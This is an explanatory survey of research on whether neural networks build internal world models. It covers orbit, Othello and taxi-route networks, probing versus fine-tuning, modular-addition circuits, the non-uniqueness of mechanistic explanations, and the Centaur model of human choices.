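Suppose an agent starts at the first of two positions on a line and can move right, move left or stay. The inputs "stay" and "right, left" leave it at position 1, while "right" and "right, stay" leave it at position 2. An experimenter tosses a coin to label each position 0 or 1, fine-tunes a network on the inputs "stay" and "right", and asks it to label all four inputs. If the network looks only at the first move, it gives these answers:

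| Labels of positions 1 and 2 | "stay" | "right, left" | "right" | "right, stay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two inputs that lead to position 1 get matching answers in two of the four rows, and the two that lead to position 2 get matching answers in all four. R-IB is therefore 6/8, or 0.75. Four pairs of inputs lead to different positions, and their answers match in 12 of 16 cases, so D-IB is 1 − 12/16, or 0.25.

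A network that used the agent's position would get an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of only 0.5, because the coin gives both positions the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect. In this example, the rescaled scores are 2 × R-IB − 1 and 2 × D-IB, so the network that looks only at the first move gets 0.5 on both. Both scores are needed because, after rescaling, a network that always answers 0 gets 1 on R-IB and 0 on D-IB, while one that guesses at random gets 0 and 1.

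For orbits, where the state varies continuously, they measured how close two answers were instead of whether the answers matched. They fine-tuned the orbit network on 100 separate tasks and compared it with a program that received the true state. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

### Positions on a line and Othello

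Vafa and colleagues applied the two scores to an agent moving along a line of two to five positions, which they call a lattice, and to the board game Othello. They trained several kinds of network on sequences of legal moves, including transformers and two older designs, RNNs and LSTMs, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary. The networks' preferred next move was legal every time on the five-position lattice and more than 99% of the time in Othello. The table gives the networks' rescaled scores. "Untrained" means a network that started from random weights and had only the fine-tuning.

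| Network | Lattice: respecting | Lattice: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN, untrained | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| RNN, trained | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

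The networks did well on lattices with few positions and worse as the number grew. In Othello, training the transformer on 20 million games barely changed its score for respecting state and lowered its score for distinguishing state.

However, the same training helped a lot when the new task was a natural question about the board. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks to report which colour had more discs. The transformer without the earlier training was right 75% of the time, and the one with it was right 96% of the time. The training also helped on two similar tasks about the balance of discs between the halves of the board and along its edges.

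The paper reports correlations of up to 0.97 between the scores and performance on these tasks, and concludes that networks with better scores transfer better. But it omits the signs of the correlations, and its published figures imply the opposite. Recalculating from those figures, with R-IB / (1 − D-IB) as the combined score, gives a correlation with accuracy of −0.96 on the edge task and −0.48 on the majority task. The untrained RNN accounts for much of the negative correlation, but both values are still negative without it. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a network will transfer badly.

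Vafa and colleagues also examined what the networks used instead of the full state. When they fine-tuned a network to output the whole Othello board, it often got the board wrong but still produced one with the right set of legal moves. The trained transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when two boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they had different ones. This fits its training, because two boards with the same legal moves often call for much the same prediction. The network may still represent the rest of the board, since other researchers have read the board from the activations of Othello networks and changed the predicted moves by editing that representation.

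### Why the orbit network may have failed

Liu and colleagues traced part of the failure on orbits to the 7,000 bins. A network starts training with no information about which bins are adjacent, so it must learn their order from the data. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe recovered a bin's position with an R² of only 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters, and a network needs accurate distances to compute forces accurately.

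Liu and colleagues then measured how the quality of this map depends on the number of bins V and the number of training examples D. For simple waves in one dimension, they found

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, a network with twice as many bins needs about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

As an alternative to bins, they gave the network the coordinates themselves. Small errors then built up from step to step until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training fixed this, because the network learned to predict from imperfect inputs. With the best settings for each method, the network using coordinates predicted better than networks using bins at every dataset size they tried.

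The network that could use a hundred past positions was Keplerian, and only the network restricted to two was Newtonian. This restriction favours Newton's rule, which needs only the last two positions and the strength of the sun's pull.

This remedy depends on the sun's pull having the same strength in all of Liu and colleagues' simulations, so that a network could learn that one value during training. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the star's mass varied tenfold, so a network would need at least three positions to work out how strongly the star pulls and predict the next position. Liu and colleagues also relied on linear probes, so it is still unclear whether their Newtonian network would pass the original test by learning to output forces.

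### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it is meant to reveal

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the orbit network did encode the force and that fine-tuning erased it. Their method, PhyIP, freezes the network's weights and trains only a linear probe on its activations. They repeated the orbit experiment and tested several methods on 50 sets of orbits from outside the training distribution:

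| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Small nonlinear probe on the frozen network | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The probe did much better on the network's activations than on the raw positions, so the network had computed something that tracks the force. After full fine-tuning, distance and speed were harder to read from the units that had changed most, while mass was as easy to read as before. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned network's forces correlated at about −0.9 with the true forces, as if the sun were pushing the planet away.

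Internò and colleagues blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That explanation fits the experiment on our own solar system. But Vafa and colleagues say they drew star masses from the full range in the experiment that produced the five strange formulas, so narrow data may not explain those formulas.

The repeat also used a higher learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights. Internò and colleagues used 0.001, while Vafa and colleagues had tried rates up to 0.0005 for the solar system and found that 0.0002 worked best. Larger steps are more likely to damage what a network has already learned, so the higher rate may have caused some of the collapse.

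The evidence that the frozen network contains Newton's law is also weak. Symbolic regression on the probe's output gave 0.1/r² plus a sine term that the paper doesn't write out. At a distance of 1, the first term is only 0.1, whereas a sine can be as large as 1. The inverse-square term also doesn't include either body's mass. On the real solar system, the probe's correlation with the true force fell to about 0.4 for Venus.

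Internò and colleagues also studied networks that predict the flow of gas. Using a probe on a network's model of a turbulent layer of gas, they recovered the rule that energy is about 1.48 times pressure, close to the true factor of 1.5. But pressure was one of the network's inputs, so a probe could have found this rule even if the network had only passed its input along. Their comparison with raw inputs doesn't rule this out, because it fitted a separate weight for each point in the gas, while the probe used the same weights everywhere.

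The results on a simulated supernova are better evidence against using fine-tuning as a test. The networks predicted the explosion badly, and a probe on the frozen activations had an average error of 140%. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, presumably because the network learned the answer during fine-tuning. So fine-tuning can make a network look either better or worse informed than it was.

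### What would decide between the two methods

Probing a frozen network and fine-tuning it measure partly different things. The probe tests whether the network has information about the force, while fine-tuning tests whether the network uses that information when it learns something new. A developer who plans to fine-tune a network has reason to care about the fine-tuning result, even if fine-tuning causes the failure.

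Neither result settles how the network predicts orbits. A curve-fitter that tracks a planet's ellipse and the planet's position on it also has most of the information needed to determine the force. Liu and colleagues' Keplerian network had an R² of about 0.9 for force, or a correlation of about 0.95. That is higher than the correlation of 0.91 from PhyIP, although Internò and colleagues used a harder test.

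A fair test would apply both methods to networks whose mechanism is already known. Researchers could build one network that computes forces and another that fits ellipses, make them equally accurate at predicting orbits, and see which method can distinguish them. They would need to fine-tune the networks with varied star masses and several learning rates. Vafa and colleagues' control program can't be used for this test, because it received the true state directly and had no learned structure that fine-tuning could damage.

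Researchers could also change the activations that encode distance in the frozen orbit network and check whether the predicted path changes as Newton's law requires.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, intervened in this way on the Manhattan network trained on random routes. They overwrote the taxi's encoded position with an intersection next to its destination and checked whether the network's next move would reach the destination from there. It did so in at least one trial for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. They conclude that the network has a highly faithful street map and uses it.

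Beckmann and colleagues traced the impossible streets to a different fault. Rides in the training data began 9 moves from their destination, but the rides used to reconstruct the map began a median of 32 moves away. On long rides, the network's signal for its current position sometimes weakened. Because the network stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activation, it could then confuse one intersection with another and make a turn that was legal only at the other. Strengthening the signal for the true position removed most of the probability of an illegal turn in the cases they examined.

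The wrong turns alone couldn't show whether the map or the taxi's position on it was wrong, which is Duhem's problem again. Beckmann and colleagues' result shows that a network can fail a test of behaviour while having an accurate internal model. It doesn't follow that the orbit network also contains the right law.

### Physical laws in tables

Much scientific data comes in tables, and some networks learn to fill in missing table entries. Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues (2026) tested four of these networks in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?*, using data generated from 316 physics equations. The networks received up to 2,000 examples from an equation and predicted its value for new inputs without further training. They generally did better than six standard methods fitted separately to each equation, and the best network, TabPFN-3, led in nearly every comparison.

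Their advantage shrank outside the range of the examples. In one test, the networks received 200 exact measurements of a swinging object whose motion gradually dies away, and had to continue the curve. All four fitted the oscillation where they had data, but within about half a swing beyond it they predicted a nearly flat line.

Tenachi and colleagues also looked for two signs that the networks use something specific to physical laws. The first was that a network's uncertainty range should shrink as fast as its errors do, because an exact law leaves no randomness. The networks' 80% ranges should then contain the right answer 80% of the time, but the two TabPFN networks' ranges contained it nearly 100% of the time once there were 200 examples. Their ranges were too wide, as if there were some noise in every measurement.

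The second sign was the use of units. Pressure divided by density has the units of speed squared, so anyone who knows that the speed of sound depends only on pressure and density can derive Newton's formula, up to a constant factor, from the units alone. Units simplify many other laws in the same way. If the networks used this, their errors should depend on how complicated each law is after the simplification. Instead, the errors depended mainly on the number of columns in the table. The networks receive only numbers, without units, so they would have had to infer this structure from the data.

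### Agents trained to predict their surroundings

If an internal model helps an agent act, training the agent to predict the results of its actions should make it more successful. Several recent training methods rely on this idea. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested it with a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on simulated household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in a bin.

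They trained three versions of the agent. The first earned rewards when its prediction resembled what happened next. The second earned rewards when its prediction resembled an observation from an unrelated moment, so it was trained on false consequences. For the third, a simulated coin toss decided the reward. The table gives the results when the agent could choose from a list of actions.

| Training | Correct predictions | Success on one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
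|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin toss | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

The agent trained on mismatched observations made much worse predictions than the untrained agent, but its success rate tripled. Without the list of actions, it succeeded on 14.5% of attempts, compared with 9.0% for the agent trained on true observations. So most of the improvement did not come from a better model of the household.

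Che and colleagues found that all three kinds of training changed the agent's behavior. The untrained agent spent 25% of its steps repeating the same cycle of actions and observations, compared with 2 or 3% for the trained agents. The trained agents also compared alternative actions more often before choosing one. On website tasks, training with coin-toss rewards raised the share of tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts from 34.8% to 39.8%.

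Correct observations did help somewhat. With the list of actions, the agent trained on them had the highest success rate on a single attempt, almost 7 percentage points above the agent with coin-toss rewards. We can conclude little from a second set of tasks, based on school science, because every agent succeeded on less than 2% of single attempts.

These results don't contradict the theorems about general agents, which apply only to agents that are competent at a wide range of goals. A more capable agent that no longer wasted steps on loops might gain more from accurate predictions. Che and colleagues also cite a Rubik's cube study with a different outcome. Training a network to predict the cube's true state made that state easier to read from the network's activations, and the networks in which it was easier to read gained more from later training on solving the cube.

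## Experiments that look inside the network

Altering part of a network, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi's encoded position, is like removing an assumption from Laplace's derivation. If the output stays the same, that part may have no role in producing it, like the fluid in the derivation. But the test can mislead when two parts do the same job, because removing either one may change nothing even though the network uses both.

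Probes can mislead too. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount in *Mechanistic?* that many badly designed probes seemed to extract more information from random activations than from those of trained networks. They write that "mechanistic interpretability", in its narrow sense, covers only research that finds the causal steps inside a network that lead from its input to its output.

In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They found one neuron whose value tracked whether a review was positive. When they held that value at one while the network generated text, it wrote positive reviews. When they held it at zero, it wrote negative ones, which showed that the network used the neuron's value to generate text.

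### What counts as a world model

Li and colleagues built such tests into a formal definition. They divide a network at some layer. The layers up to that point, f₁, turn the input into activations, and the remaining layers, f₂, turn the activations into the output. Let w be the state of the world, α the process that turns it into the network's input, φ a function that simplifies the world (for instance, to a floor plan) and g a probe. The activations contain a world model if, for every w,

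g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

In other words, applying g to the network's activations gives the same simplified picture as applying φ directly to the world. Both g and φ have to be simple. Otherwise every network would qualify, because one could pick any g and define φ as whatever g reads.

Further conditions exclude trivial cases:

- The model is *learned* if no function as simple as g can read it straight from the input.
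- It is *emergent* if no such function can read it from the output. A network that rates reviews has to represent their sentiment somewhere, so it is no surprise to find it there.
- It is *causal* if some aspect of the output depends on the activations only through the model.

If z stands for the activations and h picks out the aspect of the output, the causal condition says that there is a function φ₂ for which

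h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z))

Researchers should test this equation on altered activations as well as ordinary ones. With ordinary activations, the two sides could match simply because the probe's reading and the output both depend on the same input.

The *learned* condition is stricter than it looks, because a network that seems to have discovered hidden variables may only have passed along information from its input. The mathematician Floris Takens showed that if n variables govern a system, a record of just one quantity at 2n + 1 successive moments is usually enough to reconstruct all of them.

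The definition concerns only how a network represents the present state. A network can therefore meet every condition by representing that state accurately and still use the wrong rules to work out what happens next.

### The board inside the Othello networks

Othello players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In 2022 Kenneth Li, the first author of the definition, trained a transformer on lists of moves with another group of colleagues, without giving it the rules or the board. The definition applies to this network as follows:

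| Part of the definition | In the Othello network |
|---|---|
| World, w | A game in progress |
| Input, α(w) | The list of moves so far |
| Simplified world, φ(w) | The contents of each square |
| Probe reading, g(z) | The contents of each square, as read from the activations |
| Aspect of the output, h | The moves the network predicts as legal |

Li's group could read the board accurately with a small non-linear network, but not with a linear probe. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that a linear probe works well if it is trained to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, instead of black from white. A disc is black if it belongs to the current player and Black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and White is to move. No weighted sum of those two facts gives the colour. The network did represent the board, but the earlier linear probes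 were trained to read the wrong variable.

Not all of this board counts as learned. Othello players never remove discs, so a linear function of the move list can compute which squares are occupied. Colours are harder to compute, because a disc can change colour many times and each change depends on the discs around it. The board does count as emergent, since different boards can have the same legal moves.

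To test whether the network used the board, Li's group changed the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. The network's predictions then largely matched the legal moves on the altered board, even when no real game could reach that board. This is strong evidence for the causal condition, because the network could not have memorised the legal moves for such unreachable boards.

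However, Li and colleagues acknowledge that later studies found the network also uses brittle heuristics alongside its board model. Late in a game, for example, many of the empty squares are legal moves, so choosing any empty square would often work. The 2025 results of Vafa and colleagues fit this mixed picture, in which a network can represent the whole board but rely on only part of it. Their fine-tuned Othello network often produced the wrong board but the right legal moves.

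Li and colleagues suspect that researchers can at most hope to find a "local" world model in a general-purpose system, one that works for some inputs but not others.

### Two ways to add on a clock

The Othello researchers knew what a correct internal model would contain. But even for simple arithmetic, there can be more than one correct method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied transformers that had learned modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit. Four hours after eleven o'clock it is three o'clock, so 11 + 4 = 3 when the limit is 12. (The networks used a limit of 59.)

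After training, the networks represented numbers as points on circles. On a 12-hour clock, the number t would be at an angle of 30t degrees, with coordinates (cos 30t°, sin 30t°). That puts 11 at (0.866, −0.5) and 4 at (−0.5, 0.866).

The method that Zhong and colleagues call the Clock adds the two angles, which it does by multiplying coordinates:

x = 0.866 × (−0.5) − (−0.5) × 0.866 = 0

y = 0.866 × 0.866 + (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 1

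The point (0, 1) is at 90 degrees, which stands for 3.

The Pizza method instead finds the midpoint of the two points, (0.183, 0.183), which is at an angle of 45 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 90 degrees, so the answer is again 3. The numbers 10 and 5 also add up to 3, and their midpoint, (−0.183, −0.183), is at 225 degrees. Doubling that gives 450 degrees, the same direction as 90. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the lines for different sums cut the circle into slices.

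To choose an answer to a + b, the network gives every candidate c a score and picks the highest. On the 12-hour clock, the scores would be:

Clock: cos(30° × (a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(15° × (a − b))| × cos(30° × (a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The table compares the right answer's score with the scores of the numbers just above and below it.

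| Sum | Clock, right answer | Clock, neighbours | Pizza, right answer | Pizza, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 11 + 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

The Pizza method fails for 1 + 7 because those numbers are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, which belongs to no slice. The networks reduced this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, since a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues found that a Pizza network got 33% of sums right when restricted to one circle and 91% with three.

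They used this dependence on a − b to tell the methods apart. One network had a fixed version of attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different inputs. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in that network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. In a network with ordinary attention, the score of the right answer depended much less on a − b, as the Clock formula predicts. Both networks could add, so their answers alone would not have shown which method each used.

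### One scheme or two

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both methods are cases of one scheme. The scheme resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 11 plus 4 is 15, which leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4. The only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders is 3.

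A prime limit such as 59 doesn't allow such an exact division into groups. McCracken and colleagues found that each neuron instead responds to numbers that are close together on one of the circles. Each circle narrows down the answer, and only the right answer scores well on all of them. They tested this in networks of one to four layers by replacing the neurons' values with simple combinations of waves. The networks stayed accurate across a wide range of training settings.

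Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. If the Clock network added angles before its first layer of neurons, the inputs to that layer should form a ring, but they formed a filled disc, as in the Pizza network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

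This is good evidence that the networks begin in the same way. But Zhong and colleagues had measured a difference in the final scores, and McCracken and colleagues found that terms depending directly on a + b, as in the Clock formula, can appear in later layers of transformers. So whether the two networks have the same mechanism depends on how detailed the description is. Both use several circles to narrow down the answer, but they may do some steps of the arithmetic differently.

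### The same picture from different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that match even more closely. Each network draws a single picture by taking the position of a pixel and outputting that pixel's colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input.

One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose their favourites from 15 pictures at a time and a program varied the networks behind them to produce the next 15. Visitors had no set target, and one line of pictures led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues gave another network the same layout, started it from random weights and trained it in the usual way to copy the skull, and the resulting picture looked identical.

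Each neuron has one value per pixel, so it can be displayed as a picture. In the bred network, the skull's left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to its outline, eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two halves don't match until the final layer. Changing one weight in the bred network could alter the size of the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing any weight in the trained network only distorted the picture.

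Kumar and colleagues considered whether the trained network might be just as orderly at the level of combinations of neurons instead of single ones. This is unlikely, because they found the same contrast when they changed many weights at once in random directions.

The evidence comes from three pictures and very small networks, so it may not apply to large ones. The networks also differed in more than how they were trained. The bred network descended from networks that had drawn many other pictures, while the trained one had only ever drawn a skull. Nothing in its training required the mouth and eyes to change independently, so there was no pressure to keep them separate inside the network. Large language models train on much more varied data. Still, the example proves that networks can behave perfectly on every input and have very different internals, and the difference would matter to anyone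 who wanted to train them further.

### Many explanations of one network

Researchers who look inside a network can also find that more than one explanation fits their evidence. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and otherwise 0. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately for "1 and 0" and for "0 and 1". These methods have different intermediate steps, so it should be possible to find out which one the network uses.

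The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so Méloux and colleagues could test every circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that leads from input to output. They found 85 that each computed XOR perfectly on its own. On average, there were 536 consistent ways to read a circuit's neurons as logical operations, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They tested each match by swapping internal values between inputs. They found 159 mappings that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

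As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one successful mapping.

XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Some of the 85 circuits may also be compatible, since a network can contain several routes that each compute the answer. The number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained networks on up to four logical operations at once, perhaps because the networks had less spare capacity. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

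Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network might accept any explanation that allows this. An evaluator who makes the mechanism claim needs a stricter standard, because two explanations that agree on the tested inputs may disagree on new ones. In these experiments, choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, such as requiring a justification for leaving out the parts of the network that an explanation ignores.

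### When the mapping does the work

In most studies of larger networks, researchers use a training program to find the mapping between an algorithm and a network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this mapping can be any reversible function, one can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task. Their proof needs some further assumptions that they consider reasonable, mainly that different inputs always lead to different activations and that every layer has activations that would produce each possible output.

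The proof works because a complicated enough mapping can compute the algorithm itself. Different inputs have different activations, so the mapping can identify the input, calculate the algorithm's answer after a swap, and select activations that make the network give that answer. The network then passes every test, whatever method it normally uses.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a language model should complete with "Juana". They tried to match the models to an algorithm with one internal variable, which records whether the giver was the first or the second person named. With non-linear mappings, the match was perfect even for language models with random weights, which had not learned anything.

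The perfect match usually failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in the mapping's training data. An explanation of a network, like the network itself, can therefore seem correct on familiar cases and fail on new ones.

### Limits on the mapping

An obvious remedy is to allow only simple mappings, usually linear ones. In the experiment with names, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only after the network had learned the task. Geiger and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly. But other researchers have found non-linear representations in small networks that repeat sequences of symbols, so allowing only linear mappings could also exclude a correct explanation. Sutter and colleagues saw no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping to allow.

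*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds a limit on the size of linear mappings, so that they cannot amplify faint signals.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses an imaginary language model to show that linear mappings can still mislead. In this model, an activation n makes the next verb singular if it is negative and plural if it is positive. An added neuron g records the subject's gender, −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman", but its output connects to nothing. The model continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is", because n is −1 in both.

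Now suppose a researcher's mapping treats the sum g + n as one variable and the difference g − n as another. The sum is −4 and the difference is −2 in the sentence about the man, and the sum is 2 in the sentence about the woman. If the researcher puts the woman's sum into the man's sentence and keeps the difference at −2, g becomes 0 and n becomes 2. The model then continues with "are", as if the subject's gender determined whether the verb is plural.

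Changing g and n separately would expose the mistake, because g has no effect of its own. But in a real network, researchers don't know in advance which directions to separate. *Parasite Features* reports the same problem with linear mappings in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

In an earlier dispute over misleading interventions, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanation still lets researchers predict and manipulate the network. That is a fair defence if the aim is control, but in the example the explanation would leave the researcher with a false belief about what the network does when nobody intervenes.

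A successful match also does not determine where in the network a variable is. Locating a variable requires a stronger condition, under which each variable of the algorithm has its own separate part of the network (*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, 2026).

### Physics inside scientific networks

Interpretation is even harder when a network has learned from complex physical data. In *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics* (2026), Rosenfeld and Sonnewald examined Walrus, a network from the research group Polymathic that predicts how fluids and similar systems change over time. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-describes activations as combinations of a few features from a very large set. The autoencoder produced more than 20,000 features for a single layer of Walrus. They chose which to study using enstrophy, a measure of how strongly a fluid swirls.

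Rosenfeld and Sonnewald tested Walrus on a simple case, shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid move at different speeds. Some groups of features had similar roles in several versions of the flow, but only intermittently, and they did not correspond neatly to the components into which physicists usually divide such flows. Walrus also made systematic errors, producing flows that were sometimes too spread out and sometimes too concentrated. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald linked some of these errors to changes in which features were active.

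This is weak evidence that Walrus uses unfamiliar physics. The study covered one layer with one method, and the autoencoder may divide the activations in ways that Walrus does not. As in the dispute over the orbit network, the method could be causing the poor match. The link between features and errors is more useful because it suggests where to intervene.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues got a much clearer result in an earlier study, *From Neurons to Neutrons*. They trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei from the numbers of protons and neutrons, including binding energy, the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart. When they plotted the network's representations of different neutron numbers in three dimensions, the points formed a helix. It had kinks or clusters at the "magic numbers", such as 50 and 82, at which nuclei are unusually stable. It also wobbled between even and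 odd numbers, because neutrons form pairs.

The network organised the data in a way that physicists could recognise, without being given any theory of the nucleus. But magic numbers and pairing also leave visible patterns in binding energies, which the network was trained to output, so this structure may not count as emergent under Li and colleagues' definition. Kitouni and colleagues found the same helix when they trained a network on energies from a formula that treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid, with corrections for its shells. The helix therefore reflects the pattern of the energies, and would look the same whether they came from real nuclei or the formula.

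## Models fitted to human behaviour

Physicists know enough about nuclei to recognise the structure that Kitouni and colleagues found in their network. Psychologists still disagree about how people learn and make decisions. A network that predicts those decisions well might work as the mind does, but psychologists have no agreed account of the mind to check it against. The most debated case is Centaur, a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments.

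### What Centaur predicts

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion weights, on a dataset called Psych-101. It covers 160 experiments, with 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. The researchers rewrote each experiment by hand as text. Each transcript gives the instructions and then, trial by trial, what the participant saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. They kept Llama's own weights fixed and trained added weights, equal to 0.15% of the total, to predict only the participants' responses.

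They kept back a tenth of the participants for testing, and also tried Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. One was a variant of the two-step task. In the version that Psych-101 contains, a participant chooses between two spaceships, each of which flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. There the participant chooses between two aliens, who may or may not have treasure. The variant replaces the spaceships with magic carpets.

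Binz and colleagues scored each model by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice a participant made. Lower scores are better. A model that gives two options 50% each on every trial scores 0.69. The percentages in the table are these averages converted back into probabilities. The specialised models are existing psychological models, each written for one kind of task.

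| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| Two-step task with magic carpets | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Gambling task with three options | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | none available |

Centaur therefore predicts well even somewhat beyond its training data, but its lead over the specialised models is harder to interpret. In the gambling task, those models used settings fitted to a game with two options, and did little better than guessing. For the new participants, Binz and colleagues fitted each specialised model once for everybody, whereas psychologists usually fit such models to each person, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Centaur receives the whole session so far, so its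 predictions can adjust to a participant's habits, such as repeating the last choice.

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur's activations to predict brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. These predictions correlated better with the scans than predictions from Llama's activations did, although Centaur's training included no brain data. In a second test, with five people reading sentences, Centaur's average correlation was only 0.007 higher than Llama's. A network and a brain that respond to the same choices and rewards can correlate without processing them in the same way, so these correlations are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) reports high similarity to the same brain data from a procedure that used no network activations.

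### Removing the task

If Centaur predicts choices by processing the task as people do, its predictions should get worse when the task is missing from the transcript. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could still beat the specialised models without the task. They attribute much of its advantage to patterns in the sequence of choices.

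Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur with three kinds of altered transcript on the four tasks it had predicted best. One kind left out the instructions, another left out everything except the choices, and the third replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when it had only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions.

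Some press coverage, including Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, made the result sound stronger than it was. The article reported that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers when told to choose option A. But Liu and Ding measured how well Centaur predicted people's choices, correct or not, and its predictions were significantly worse in all three conditions than with intact transcripts.

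The test with misleading instructions also has a flaw. The transcript still contained the participant's real choices, which did not follow the instruction to press J. A human reader asked to predict the next key press would notice this and ignore the instruction too. The choices also give information about the task. In a gambling game, a long run of presses on one key suggests that this key has been paying off.

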